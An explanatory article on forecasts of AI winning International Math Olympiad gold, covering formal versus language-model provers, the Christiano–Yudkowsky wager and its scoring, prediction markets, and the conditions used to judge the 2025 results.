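> 2(a + b + c)² · [1/(a(a + b)) + 1/(b(b + c)) + 1/(c(c + a))] ≥ 27.

The trick is to rewrite 2(a + b + c)² as (a + b + c) · [(a + b) + (b + c) + (c + a)]. The left side is then a product of three sums with three terms each. By Hölder's inequality, a standard result, such a product is at least the cube of a sum whose terms are the cube roots of the products of matching terms. Here the first terms multiply to a · (a + b) · 1/(a(a + b)) = 1, as do the second terms and the third terms, so the left side is at least (1 + 1 + 1)³ = 27.

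Selsam wanted to program the general strategy, which was to choose one of about a dozen standard theorems, rewrite the goal until it resembled that theorem, apply the theorem and tidy up. A neural network would learn which theorem to choose and how to rewrite the goal.

People would need to write many such strategies. In *Building geometry solvers for the IMO Grand Challenge*, Han described a summer working with Selsam and estimated that even a superhuman geometry solver would be only a quarter of a solution to the challenge. Provers that relied more on learning also depended on human work. GPT-f, an OpenAI system in which a language model suggests proof steps, could call Lean's simplification command. As Selsam noted in the 2021 discussion with Rute, that command relied on thousands of lines of code and ten thousand lemmas that users had marked for it.

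### From 99% to "underdog"

In May 2021 Rute wrote that a team that "miraculously" produced pure natural-language solutions would deserve the cover of Nature or Science. Selsam, the challenge's founder, agreed that this would be "absolutely amazing" and bet that the committee would accept it as a win. Selsam also expected that the committee might have to relax the open-source rule if the winning network was a company's only billion-dollar model. Buzzard refused to make either exception in 2025.

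Rute gave probabilities for this expectation in January 2023, in the thread that Lacker had started. Rute had been 99% sure that the first computer solutions to the challenge would be formal, but was only 80% sure after Minerva, a Google language model that wrote solutions in ordinary mathematical prose. For Rute, the question was whether nonsense is a fundamental property of language models or a fault that developers could fix without formalizing everything.

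Rute also recalled that Selsam had once thought natural-language success so unlikely that he promised, in a section of a blog post called "ML-topia", to resign if it happened. Selsam joined the conversation the next day and joked, "I did resign! I just got a new job." He also wrote that the formal approach was "now the underdog".

Commelin asked whether there had been a breakthrough. Selsam said that there had not, and that this was the point:

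1. The language models of 2023 were the same models that a few years earlier could not write coherent sentences, only bigger.
2. Making them bigger reliably lowers their perplexity, a measure of how badly they predict text. A perplexity of 10 means that a model is on average as unsure of the next word as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones.
3. Lower perplexity reliably makes the models more capable.
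4. There was still plenty of computing power and data left to use, and there were easy improvements to make to the algorithms.

Selsam therefore expected olympiad problems to be solved as a side effect of general progress, while the formal approach needed hard work that people had little incentive to do. He conceded that current models were "nowhere near" and that anyone who didn't know their history would be right to dismiss them. The third step is the weakest because, even if it holds, it doesn't establish how low perplexity must go before a model can write an olympiad proof. When another user asked for a median year, Selsam didn't give one.

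Mario Carneiro, a Lean developer, replied that the extrapolation had an economic limit. Only large companies could run the biggest models, and if the models kept growing they would become "national level artifacts." Their owners would eventually stop spending that much on a mathematics problem, especially once someone had shown that it could be done. The cost per computation would fall, but model sizes were growing much faster than costs were falling. Siddhartha Gadgil, a mathematician, answered that large models were becoming utilities like power plants, which few companies build but almost everyone uses.

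Carneiro was right that large companies would control the strongest models. OpenAI and Google both won gold in 2025 with systems the public could not use at the time. But the companies did want to spend money on mathematics, and using the models became cheap. *The Month AI Conquered Math* quotes an August 2026 announcement by OpenAI of ten results on long-standing open problems. OpenAI put the total cost of the tokens needed to find the solutions at roughly $2,000. That excludes the cost of training the model, which is the power plant in Gadgil's comparison.

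### Christiano's easy year

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, gave AI an 8% chance in 2022 of winning gold by the 2025 contest. Before that contest, he wrote in a comment on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* that he had mainly worried that a more traditional theorem prover, such as GPT-f, would win gold in a year when the cutoff was 28 or less. He thought a language model was very unlikely to solve hard combinatorics problems, which involve counting or arranging things and often need a new idea specific to the problem. He thought a machine had a better chance at geometry, functional equations, inequalities in three variables and equations in whole numbers, along with the two easiest problems on the exam, and estimated that these would be enough for gold in 10–20% of years.

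The 2024 result closely fits this description. Google DeepMind's formal systems solved four problems in geometry, algebra and number theory, and failed the other two, both in combinatorics. They scored one point below the gold cutoff.

Christiano was wrong about which method would win gold in 2025, but partly right about which mathematics would be hard. Language models won gold, and the one problem they missed was a hard combinatorics problem about covering a grid with tiles. Formal systems had also failed on combinatorics the year before, so the weakness wasn't specific to language models. It no longer held AI systems back in 2026, when they achieved perfect scores.

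### The lead changes

AlphaProof's success strengthened the case for formal methods well into 2025. That April, van Doorn (2025), in *Proof or Bluff*, highlighted a paper of the same name that tested the latest public models on the problems of the USA's national olympiad. The models averaged less than 2 points out of 42. Van Doorn took this as evidence that complicated mathematical reasoning needs a trusted verifier such as Lean, but allowed that new techniques might change that. Buzzard agreed, contrasting AlphaProof's respectable IMO score with the "abysmal" answers he had seen language models give to Putnam problems. Oliver Nash, another Lean user, also favored a proof checker but warned that problems this hard make progress difficult to measure. He added that many good mathematicians without olympiad training would do dismally on them too.

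The evidence in that discussion quickly went out of date. Less than a day after van Doorn's post, another user reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored about 25% on the same exam. Several participants had also been testing models on a textbook theorem, that every sequentially compact metric space is compact. Gemini 2.5 gave a circular proof, deriving the theorem from another true theorem and then assuming the original when asked to prove the second. About two weeks later, users reported a correct proof from OpenAI's o4-mini.

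Three months after these exchanges, OpenAI and Google announced gold-medal results in natural language. Asher (2025) opened a discussion that weekend, *OpenAI IMO Gold Medal*, in which Rute wrote that in 2024 Lean had been "the first and at the time only way to do well on the IMO" and that this was starting to change. Asher said that many people, including himself, had been wrong.

The formal systems were not far behind. The contest's coordinators had wanted companies to wait at least a week before announcing results, but OpenAI announced its result right after the closing ceremony and Google two days later, while Harmonic was still holding back its Lean proofs. The gap was therefore smaller than the order of publication suggests, although Harmonic's system may have had an easier task.

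In 2023, Rute revised the forecast of which kind of system would win gold first, raising the probability of the actual outcome from 1% to 20%. This was a large improvement, from −6.6 to −2.3 bits on the logarithmic score. Selsam gave no number but had the better explanation. In *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, Willison (2025) quotes OpenAI's Alexander Wei as saying that the company had not used a "narrow, task-specific methodology." Without a paper on the methods, one forum user found it hard to believe that OpenAI had not tuned the model for the contest. Later results make that doubt less important. In Epoch AI's *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*, the mathematician Daniel Litt remarked that basically every frontier model had won gold on the latest IMO.

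Forecasters wrongly treated an exact checker as necessary for training, when it was only helpful. OpenAI found a way to reward good proofs without Lean. Wei told Scientific American that proofs are not trivial to evaluate, and that this made them a useful step toward real tasks, where an answer may be mostly correct or badly presented.

The two approaches also became more similar. As Asher explained, researchers had earlier built formal provers by translating many problems into Lean and training a search program on them, much as others had done for Go. By 2025 they were increasingly teaching general language models to write Lean. Selsam had expected formal provers to fall behind as language models scaled, but provers built this way could benefit from the same scaling.

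### Proofs too long to read

The argument about grading was weak for the olympiad but strong for research. Olympiad solutions are usually a few pages long, and 91 coordinators were already in Australia to mark them in 2025. An AI proof of an open conjecture may be hundreds of pages long, and there is no official solution to compare it with.

On the day OpenAI announced its gold medal, Rute asked the forum whether people would read an AI's claimed solution to an open problem if it came in English instead of Lean. One mathematician would give it perhaps ten minutes, another user answered "No", and Jiang would read the first attempt but might not read a second. *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed*, written by a mathematician for Scientific American, made the same point by imagining a letter containing a proof from an unknown correspondent in India. Judging the proof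 could take hours of reading, but a proof assistant could check its logic if the sender had written it in the right syntax.

Myers observed in April 2025 that people would have to check many of a particular AI's proofs before they could trust it, and that this trust would not necessarily carry over to its next version. By late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were publishing Lean versions alongside some of their proofs of major open problems.

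## Who bet on olympiad gold, and who won?

Christiano's 2022 forecast of an 8% chance of olympiad gold was one side of a wager with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who took the other side at 16%. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and is best known for arguing that advanced AI will probably kill everyone. He won the wager in July 2025, at the last contest that counted. The two had staked only their credibility as forecasters, but about 2,900 people traded in a prediction market based on the wager, and others put money on the same event.

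### From takeoff speeds to the olympiad

The wager grew out of a dispute about "takeoff", the period in which AI goes from useful to overwhelmingly powerful. Christiano expected a gradual takeoff. In a 2018 essay, he predicted that the world economy would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated that essay in a conversation that MIRI published in November 2021. Yudkowsky expected economic growth to stay near 5% a year until an AI abruptly ended the world. He agreed that every breakthrough has forerunners, but argued that a forerunner with 95% of the technology has nowhere near 95% of the effect. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their Flyer, he wrote, but these "weren't prototypes that flew but 80% slower." He also argued that chimpanzees share most of the human brain's design but have far less than a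 tenth of the human impact. Christiano had already argued in his essay that evolution never selected chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas engineers try to make each AI system more useful than the last, so AI's usefulness should rise more smoothly.

Both views are hard to test before the takeoff happens. In the comments under the conversation, Christiano asked Yudkowsky for predictions on the record, so that in five years they would not both be claiming that hindsight favored them. Christiano had suggested theorem proving as a possible early indicator, because it lets people assess large models without multibillion-dollar investments. Yudkowsky thought he might be the more optimistic of the two about it. He wrote that he would not be surprised by shocking headlines about theorem proving in 2023 and the IMO Grand Challenge being met in 2024. Christiano thought the challenge was significantly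 more than five years away. He put the chance of success at about 1% for 2024, raised that to perhaps 2% after a little more thought, and gave under 4% for the end of 2025.

Another participant mentioned that Metaculus gave the challenge about an 8% chance of being met by 2025, with a median date of 2039. "Ha! Okay then," Yudkowsky replied, and said that his own probability was at least 16%. He later described this as looking at the Metaculus forecast and doubling it, so the winning number didn't come from a detailed model of theorem proving. When Yudkowsky noticed that the Grand Challenge required an open-source system, he dropped that condition and kept the 16% for the technical capability alone. The Metaculus question still included the condition, so his forecast was for a slightly easier event.

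Christiano had based his 4% estimate on memories of the olympiad from 2008, so he went through the ten exams from 2011 to 2020 and imagined how a very impressive automated prover would do on each. He judged gold unlikely in four of those years, tough but possible in another four, and possible in 2011 and 2015. He realized that he had underestimated how often four complete solutions are enough for gold, and that an AI team could try every year until it got an easy exam. He wrote that he was "feeling bad about my 4%," raised his probability of gold to 8%, and gave 4% instead to a harder event, solving the hardest problem on the exam.

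During the exchange, Yudkowsky asked how much warning Christiano expected to get. He argued that skeptics who say something is many years away are right in most years, but often keep saying so until shortly before it happens. He doubted that anyone can reliably rule out an achievement more than about two years ahead, except in the most obvious cases. Christiano answered that his horizon depended on how long and robust a trend he was extrapolating. Theorem proving had attracted little investment and had hardly any trend, so he considered four years fairly short. AI reached olympiad gold three years and eight months after the exchange.

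### The terms

Christiano wrote down the terms of the bet in February 2022, when OpenAI announced its formal prover for school competition problems. His *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* defined the event as an AI, built before the contest, winning gold at the olympiad of 2022, 2023, 2024 or 2025 under the time limits and other conditions of the Grand Challenge. Neither man required the system to be open. Silver and bronze did not count, though Christiano thought them much more likely than gold, at perhaps 20%. He emailed Yudkowsky to let him name a higher probability, and afterward treated the 16% as final.

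The stake was credit on the logarithmic score:

- An AI wins gold: log₂(0.16 / 0.08) = 1 bit to Yudkowsky
- No AI wins gold: log₂(0.92 / 0.84) ≈ 0.13 bits, or about an eighth of a bit, to Christiano

The payoffs are unequal because both men thought gold unlikely, so a year without it would have been weak evidence of who was the better forecaster. Christiano would have had to win about eight bets like this to gain what Yudkowsky could gain from one. The terms favor neither man if the true chance of gold, p, is about 12%, because Yudkowsky's expected gain of p bits then equals his expected loss of 0.13 × (1 − p) bits. A higher chance favors Yudkowsky, and a lower one favors Christiano.

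One reader of Christiano's post translated the bits into a bet between two people who start with 1,000 units of play money each. Christiano risks 333 units against Yudkowsky's 37, odds of nine to one. If an AI wins gold, Yudkowsky ends with 1,333 units and Christiano with 667, a ratio of two to one. If none does, Christiano ends with 1,037 and Yudkowsky with 963.

Christiano at first wrote that anyone who had trusted the two equally should give Yudkowsky twice the weight if he won. A reader objected that neither had studied the question much, and suggested a factor of about 1.05 instead. Christiano largely agreed and moved the passage to a footnote. He conceded that the wager compared a few hours of his thinking with a few hours of Yudkowsky's, whereas people wanted to know whose model of AI was right.

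Yudkowsky beat Christiano but still scored poorly in absolute terms. He gave gold a 16% chance, which earns −2.6 bits, against −3.6 for Christiano. A commenter in the same discussion gave 30%, based only on an intuition that the task would be easier than most people thought, and beat Yudkowsky by 0.9 bits and Christiano by 1.9. Christiano was uneasy that his position was the more extreme one. He would have preferred a bet in which Yudkowsky made the surprising claim and he stood closer to 50%.

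Yudkowsky and Christiano had looked for something to bet on. Yudkowsky listed outcomes he thought more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, including ordinary programmers earning $10 million a year, the world economy doubling within four years, and someone spending $10 trillion to train a single model. Christiano didn't expect the salaries or the training run either. He offered to bet on fast economic growth, but found it hard to write terms that would let Yudkowsky collect before the world was about to end.

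### What a loss was supposed to change

Christiano wrote in advance that if he lost, he would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 (AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did) from 25% to something like 40%. He would also raise his probability of a hard takeoff, the sudden kind Yudkowsky expected, from 30% to perhaps 50%, and would suspect that his error bars were too narrow in general.

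The first of these shifts doubles the odds, from 1:3 to 2:3. It implies that Christiano thought an early gold medal about twice as likely in a world headed for transformative AI by 2040 as in one that was not. It also implies how little he would have learned from winning. His 25% has to equal the average of what he would believe after each outcome, weighted by the chance of that outcome:

> 0.25 = 0.08 × 0.40 + 0.92 × x, so x ≈ 0.237

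If no AI had won gold, then, he should have lowered his forecast by only about one percentage point.

Christiano gave some of his reasons for why an olympiad result should matter so much to a forecast about the economy in a 2023 online discussion of another olympiad bet. He put olympiad problems roughly halfway between the questions machines could already answer and the hardest research problems, measured by the time a person needs to solve them. He guessed that about a thousand to ten thousand times more computing power, or equivalent improvements in algorithms, would take AI from olympiad gold to transformative research, provided that developers also gathered suitable data and feedback.

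He was more modest about what the wager could show about takeoff. In 2022 he called it mostly a test of one intuition about a field he had never worked in. He thought it would reveal little about whether trends in AI can be extrapolated, since theorem proving had almost no trend, or about whether progress is smooth in crowded and profitable areas, since it was not such an area. The way the medal was won weakens the case for a hard takeoff a little further. Christiano had said that a loss would suggest that takeoff depends on engineering effort and social facts more than on "a slow march of smooth ML scaling." But the winning systems were general language models, which had been improving quickly for years, and Google DeepMind's silver medal had given a year's warning. On the other hand, OpenAI's Noam Brown said that the result used recently developed techniques and surprised even many researchers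 at the company.

Christiano had also said that he would update less if AI won gold in only some of the four years and could not solve the hardest problems, which is what happened. He conceded by confirming to Manifold, the prediction market platform, that its market on the wager should resolve yes. In the spring of 2025, Yudkowsky had replied on the market's page that he expected the two of them to work out how the debate had settled and, he hoped, to write it up (*Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*). Neither is known to have published such an account, or to have said whether Christiano changed his probabilities as planned. He may already have changed them for other reasons. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) that many people by then put the chance of transformative AI by 2040 far above 40%, and gave 40% to dates like 2029.

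### The hardest problem

Mowshowitz thought the wager's outcome was not clear-cut, because much of Christiano's doubt had been about the hardest problem. Christiano gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve it at any of the four olympiads. He had to specify the hardest problem in advance, so he defined it as problem 6, unless problem 6 was geometry, or problem 6 was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics. In those cases it would be problem 3.

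Readers disagreed about whether solving the hardest problem would be easier for an AI than winning gold. One thought it would be, because the olympiad's organizers choose problems that are hard for people. Problem 3 of 2005, an inequality, has a one-line computer proof if somebody has already programmed the right method. Christiano accepted much of this. He said there might easily be a 10% chance that the hardest problem in one of the four years would be an inequality in three variables, and a 50% chance that a serious team could then solve it. Together these give a 5% chance, which is more than he had originally given for an AI solving the hardest problem by any route.

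A former silver medalist, who had since served on the jury of a contest with a reputation for being harder than the IMO, argued the opposite, saying that existing software for solving systems of polynomial equations could probably handle most olympiad geometry. That would earn a machine 14 points on an exam with two geometry problems, and it could get the rest from easy combinatorics and standard types of equation. On the 2015 exam, a machine might score 35 this way while being nowhere near able to solve problem 6. The systems that won gold in 2025 also scored 35 without solving problem 6, but they did so by writing prose arguments.

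Christiano's rule for choosing the hardest problem almost mattered in 2024. AlphaProof solved problem 6, a question about functions that only five students solved. But problem 6 was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics, so under the rule the hardest problem was problem 3, which AlphaProof failed. In 2025 the hardest problem under the rule was problem 6, a tiling problem that every AI system failed.

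So Christiano was right about the hardest problem but lost on gold, and he earned no credit from Yudkowsky on the hardest problem because Yudkowsky never gave a probability for it. In 2021 Christiano had also suggested another side bet, on whether an AI that won gold would solve all six problems. He put the chance at only about 20% and guessed that Yudkowsky would go higher, but they didn't agree on terms for that bet either. AIs first got perfect scores in 2026, a year after the window closed.

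### The market on the wager

Soon after Christiano published the terms, Austin Chen, a co-founder of Manifold, where traders bet play money called mana, opened a market on whether an AI would win gold in time. The market would resolve yes if either Christiano or Yudkowsky acknowledged that an AI had succeeded, so traders had to predict the two men's judgment as well as the AI's performance.

| Date | Price of "yes" | What had happened |
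|---|---|---|
| Early 2022 | 58%, then 40% | One trader pushed the price down |
| July 25, 2024 | about 69% | Google DeepMind announced its silver-medal result |
| Autumn 2024 | about 70% | OpenAI had released its first reasoning model, o1 |
| January 2025 | about 85% | OpenAI had announced o3, a stronger reasoning model |
| Spring 2025 | 82% | |
| June 2025 | 58% | |
| July 12, 2025 | 45% | The contest was three days away |
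| Just before July 19, 2025 | about 40% | The students had sat the exam |
| After OpenAI's announcement of July 19, 2025 | 93% | |

The early prices were far above what either party to the wager believed. The trader who bought "no" until the price fell from 58% to 40% called it a steal, but complained that the money would be locked up for years. Anyone who agreed with Christiano could expect to profit by pushing the price much lower, but would have to wait until 2025 to collect. Manifold's staff were considering remedies, including small interest-free loans and a fee on idle cash. The price of 40% turned out to be a better forecast than Yudkowsky's, by 1.3 bits. The traders of 2022 may not have known much, though, since a price that few people have a reason to correct can also be right by luck. The price did not stay at 40%, and one participant later recalled buying at something like 20%.

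AlphaProof had a more lasting effect on the traders' views. At 69%, Yudkowsky could expect to gain about 0.65 bits from the wager. The traders' remaining doubts were mostly about conditions. In the autumn of 2024, traders in *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* worried that Google DeepMind might not be able to cut days of computation to 4.5 hours, that the 2025 exam might not suit machines, or that the company might not try. Then o3 provided a second route to gold. Some thought the jump to 85% was too large, because reasoning models still had trouble writing rigorous proofs and traders had heard nothing about AlphaProof since July.

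The price fell by almost half between spring and July, and *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* stood at 45% on July 12. Public evidence gave some support for the drop. Google DeepMind had announced no successor to AlphaProof, and most public language models had done terribly on the proofs of the USA's national olympiad. A rival Manifold market counted only results on the 2025 exam reported within a month of the contest. In June it stood at 45%, while the market on the wager stood at 58%, according to Manifold's *When would AI first get a gold medal or equivalent in IMO*. Part of the gap may therefore have reflected traders' hopes of a generous or late ruling.

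The market's fall from 82% to 45% made its forecast worse, lowering its score from −0.3 bits to −1.2. A forecaster who studied the exam closely could do better. Before the contest, Greg Burnham of Epoch AI gave AlphaProof a 70% chance of gold. Nearly all of that probability came from the case in which the exam had at most one hard combinatorics problem. The exam had just one, but language models won the medal, and Burnham said he had not expected them to improve at proofs so soon.

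In the discussion under *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, Cole Wyeth, who had bought at about 20% and made a profit of 106 mana, said that the headline result was obviously going to happen. Garrett Baker replied that expecting something eventually is very different from expecting it now, from this company. The price of 40% a few days earlier supports Baker's point.

### Bets for money

In early 2023, a user of the discussion site LessWrong bet Michael Vassar, a former president of the institute that became MIRI, $500 at even odds that an AI would win olympiad gold by 2026. They arranged the bet on Twitter and used the conditions of a Metaculus question, except its requirement that the system be open-source. The AI had to earn the equivalent of a gold medal on the most recent olympiad, so that an old exam with solutions already online would not count. Mowshowitz agreed to rule on any dispute.

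In July 2023 the forecasting crowd's median date for olympiad gold was still 2028. By that forecast, gold any earlier had less than an even chance, so even odds favored Vassar. The LessWrong user thought the missing ingredient was a better way to search for proofs, similar to AlphaZero's, and took AlphaProof's silver medal in 2024 as a sign that they were about to win the bet. A year later both gold-medal results satisfied the terms, which did not specify what kind of system had to succeed. There is no public record of whether Vassar paid.

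In 2023, Mikhail Samin, an AI safety advocate, also bet on AI winning olympiad gold, which he thought had a better than 70% chance of happening by 2027. The amount at stake and the other party are unknown. After the 2025 results, he said the markets had been "incredibly underpriced, especially for the past year."

Traders put much larger sums into a public market on whether an AI would win gold by December 31, 2025. Struct's *AI wins math olympiad in 2025* records about $1 million in trading volume and 929 traders. Before the contest, a trader in Manifold's *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad* was puzzled that real-money markets stood near 30% when Manifold was near 70%. Another suggested that the real-money contracts probably required an open-source AI. The rules of the market that Struct recorded named the IMO Grand Challenge and the AIMO Prize as the deciding sources,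 and neither had declared a winner. In late trades a "yes" contract cost a tenth of a cent, so people who had correctly predicted gold-medal scores and bought "yes" there held contracts worth almost nothing.

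## Why did the same olympiad result settle some questions and not others?

OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 points in July 2025, but forecasting questions about the result were resolved differently because they set different conditions for the same medal. Christiano conceded his wager with Yudkowsky, and by July 22 the mathematics entry in Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on this Olympiad* had resolved yes. A week later, a Manifold question about publicly accessible AI resolved no. In the real-money market, "yes" was eventually priced at a tenth of a cent, and a Metaculus question about open-source AI stayed open.

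### Christiano's terms

Christiano wrote the most detailed conditions in a comment on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, shortly before the 2025 contest. He would concede if there was a credible public announcement that an AI built before July 15, the first day of the exam, had completely solved enough of that year's problems to earn gold. He then went through ways an announcement might leave room for doubt, often adding that he didn't expect the case to come up.

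The table applies his conditions to both gold medals and, as if he had written them a year earlier, to Google DeepMind's silver medal.

| Condition | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 (2024) | OpenAI's model (2025) | Gemini Deep Think (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built before the contest, with no changes after developers saw the problems | Probably met | Benefit of the doubt | Benefit of the doubt |
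| 4.5 hours for each day's problems | Failed, up to three days | Met | Met |
| One final proof per problem | Met | Met | Met |
| Enough complete solutions for gold | Failed, 28 points against a cutoff of 29 | Met, 35 against 35 | Met, 35 against 35 |
| Defensible grading | Met | Met, by the company's own panel | Met, by IMO graders |
| Formal statement gives no help | Probably met | Not relevant | Not relevant |

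The 2024 result therefore fails on two counts. Some people thought the missing point was a technicality. In the discussion that Jiang opened before the 2025 contest, Ralph Furman called the 2024 performance morally a gold, because any student who solved those four problems would surely pick up a mark on one of the other two. Myers disagreed, writing that partial credit on the hardest problems is difficult to get and that the most obvious ideas may earn nothing. Christiano avoids this argument by ruling out partial credit.

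Companies often report how long a system took on each problem rather than on a whole day's exam, so Christiano gave a rule for converting one into the other. Unless the system had an explicit method for allocating time, he would assume that it divided its time equally among the problems it hadn't yet solved. If a system solves problem 4 almost instantly, for example, it has 4.5 hours left for the other two problems, or 2.25 hours each. A solution to problem 5 would then count if it took two hours but not if it took three. Of the four solutions in 2024, only the one that took minutes is sure to count under this rule, so the score could fall from 28 points to 7.

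Christiano would assume that a system designed to use huge amounts of computing had run too long if the company didn't say how long it took, even when asked. Austin Chen, who ran the market on the wager, was more cautious. He said it might be best to wait for more information if Yudkowsky thought a result looked good but couldn't tell how long it had taken.

### One attempt or many

A system that wins gold 5% of the time has about a 99.4% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰) of winning at least once in a hundred independent attempts. If a company can make a hundred attempts and report the best, readers learn very little from its announcement about how good the system is.

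Christiano therefore required the software and its settings to be chosen before the exam, for a computer cluster that already existed. A company could not define a hundred systems and announce whichever won, or run one system a hundred times for 4.5 hours each. It could divide its cluster into a hundred parts and try a different approach on each, as long as an automatic rule picked the result. A hundred companies could also enter separately, and he would concede if any of them succeeded. Allowing separate entries brings back some of the luck he had excluded, but the bet was about whether any AI would win gold.

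For natural-language proofs, the AI could write any number of drafts but had to choose one for grading. Myers wanted the same rule, with a limit on length. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed* pointed out that students' scores would probably improve too if they could submit the best of several attempts. A trader on Manifold thought the number of attempts didn't matter for formal proofs, since nobody would have to read the failures, even if there were a billion. But a person would still have to mark every natural-language submission.

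The formal route has a different loophole. Buzzard noted that a team can choose how to translate each problem and may try several versions until it finds one its machine can handle. He had suggested that the organizers publish an official Lean translation, but they didn't reply. Christiano would accept a formal version only if seeing it would give a human contestant no meaningful help. He also required the AI to find the answer itself when a problem asked for one. Harmonic's Aristotle would fail this condition if, as Myers suspected, its input file contained the answers.

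### The contest or the calendar year

Yudkowsky had spoken in 2021 of the technical capability existing by the end of 2025. Christiano took the bet to be about an AI built before the olympiad. Manifold changed the market's title to "by the end of 2025" in July 2024, on the day Google DeepMind announced its silver medal. Chen treated the later deadline as valid unless Yudkowsky objected.

The extra months matter because solutions appear online soon after the exam. One trader in *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* called the December deadline "nuts," expecting some company to release a model in the autumn, report a gold-level score on the July problems and say it had filtered them out of the training data. Nobody outside the company could confirm the filtering. Since either man's acknowledgment was enough, a disagreement between the two would also count as "yes."

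DeepSeekMath-V2, released in November 2025, was close to this scenario. If the July systems had each solved one problem fewer, Yudkowsky might have claimed victory based on DeepSeek's model. Christiano had said he wouldn't love such a claim but it would not be crazy, and the two of them would have predicted different events. He would have given the looser version 10% instead of 8%. Against Yudkowsky's 16%, that would have reduced Yudkowsky's gain from 1 bit to log₂(0.16 / 0.10) ≈ 0.68 bits.

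Traders had also argued about whether older exams could count. In early 2025 a user named AdamK proposed testing OpenAI's o3-mini on the 2024 problems, and thought that a gold-level score should settle the wager if the model had never seen them. Eric Neyman argued that the market should plainly resolve no if o3 succeeded on the 2024 exam but no AI built before the 2025 contest won gold there. Christiano said in the discussion of *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* that he would now judge only on the 2025 exam. He later wrote that allowing any historical exam was "obviously not what we had in mind" and would have deserved a much higher probability. But Yudkowsky's original statement had suggested a set of past olympiad problems kept out of training as one way to show the capability, so this was less obvious than Christiano claimed.

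Past exams have counted elsewhere. *When will an AI win a Gold Medal* (qumeric, 2022), a Metaculus question, was about the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest. It resolved as February 3, 2025, when no such olympiad was taking place, so a test on an earlier contest must have been enough. A similar rule for mathematics could have let AdamK's proposed test settle the mathematics question without waiting for July.

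Manifold had doubts about the wording of the wager market. Its staff could add a second version of a play-money question in sweepcash, which winners could exchange for real money. According to Manifold's *Sweepstakes FAQ*, the staff, not the question's creator, decided the outcome of the sweepcash version, and they preferred questions with "clear, unambiguous criteria." They opened a sweepcash version of the wager market but soon closed it. When a trader asked why in *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Manifold answered that the criteria weren't good enough and that it had acted "in haste." This is why some copies of the question show the result "N/A", dated December 9. That was in 2024, seven months before any AI won gold, and the play-money market stayed open.

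### Who marked OpenAI's proofs

Olympiad grading is partly a negotiation. In *IMO 2024 and 2025*, vEnhance (2025) describes the process from experience as a coordinator. The organizers fix a marking scheme before the exam. Afterward, each country's leader and coordinators appointed by the host country review the students' solutions. The leader argues for marks, and the coordinators keep the standard the same for everyone. Christiano accounted for this in his terms. If an AI's grade was in doubt, he would imagine an effective leader arguing its case and estimate the probability that the proofs would get full marks. But he would lean against the AI if a proof was so unlike human work, for example in length, that nobody could tell how the jury would treat it.

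Myers had said in June 2025 that a proper test needed coordinators who had marked students' work on the same problems. Google DeepMind arranged this. OpenAI instead relied on three former medalists, who graded each proof independently and then agreed on a score. Myers, who was at the contest, did not think any of its 91 coordinators had taken part in OpenAI's grading.

The proofs were also hard to read. OpenAI's researcher Alexander Wei apologized for their "distinct style", and the sentences were often ungrammatical. One forum user could not follow them and concluded that the score depended on how charitable the grader was. Jiang skimmed some of them and found them efficient and quite clear. *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* explains that a clean proof along expected lines is quick to grade, but that coordinators must work through a messy one to decide whether it is valid and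 how many points to deduct for any gap. The coordinator also wanted to see the prompts. The answer to problem 4 involved the number 6, so a prompt containing that number would have counted as cheating.

Losing one point would have put OpenAI's score below the gold cutoff. A skeptical commenter on *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* accepted that the performance was roughly real, even if fairer judges might have docked enough points to miss gold. Christiano had decided beforehand not to argue over whether a proof deserved six points or seven. He expected companies to grade their own work and would accept any conclusion that looked defensible. OpenAI had published its proofs for anyone to check, and no serious error is known, which was enough for the wager. A question that required official marks would have had to rely on Google's result.

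Official marks didn't settle everything about Google's result either. The IMO's president confirmed the score, but the organizers could vouch only for the proofs, not for how the company had obtained them. Willison emphasized in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that Google DeepMind had given its model a collection of high-quality solutions and some general tips on olympiad problems. None of Christiano's conditions ruled this out, and students prepare in much the same way.

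### The dispute over timing

OpenAI announced its result on July 19 at about 6 p.m. in eastern Australia, where the contest had taken place, after the award ceremony but before the closing party. At the party, Myers spoke to the IMO's secretary general, Ria van Huffel, who let him report that the jury and coordinators generally thought it "rude and inappropriate" for AI developers to announce results so close to the contest, when attention belonged to the students.

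Noam Brown replied that an IMO board member had asked OpenAI to wait until after the award ceremony, and that it had done so. He said that nobody had asked for a longer delay and that the IMO had never offered OpenAI a natural-language alternative to the Lean event. Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, said that his company had delayed its announcement because the IMO's board had originally asked all AI laboratories to wait until experts had verified the results and the students had received the recognition they deserved. Google announced its result on July 21, after getting permission.

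These accounts can all be true. The longer request reached the companies cooperating with the IMO, and OpenAI wasn't one of them. OpenAI could have asked more people what the organizers wanted, and because it chose not to cooperate, it also didn't get an official grade. But bad manners don't affect whether the proofs were correct.

A quick announcement is useful to a forecaster because it limits the time a company could have spent adjusting its system to the problems. Christiano gave companies the benefit of the doubt if they made their attempt within a week of the contest, but would grow suspicious after that. A company can avoid this suspicion and still delay its announcement out of courtesy if it gives its proofs to the organizers at once.

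### Public and open systems

Manifold's *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* (2025) resolved no on July 29. To resolve yes, it required credible evidence that people outside the developing company had been able to run the AI and produce gold-level solutions. Neither gold-medal system met that requirement, and the public models that MathArena tested had scored far too low for gold.

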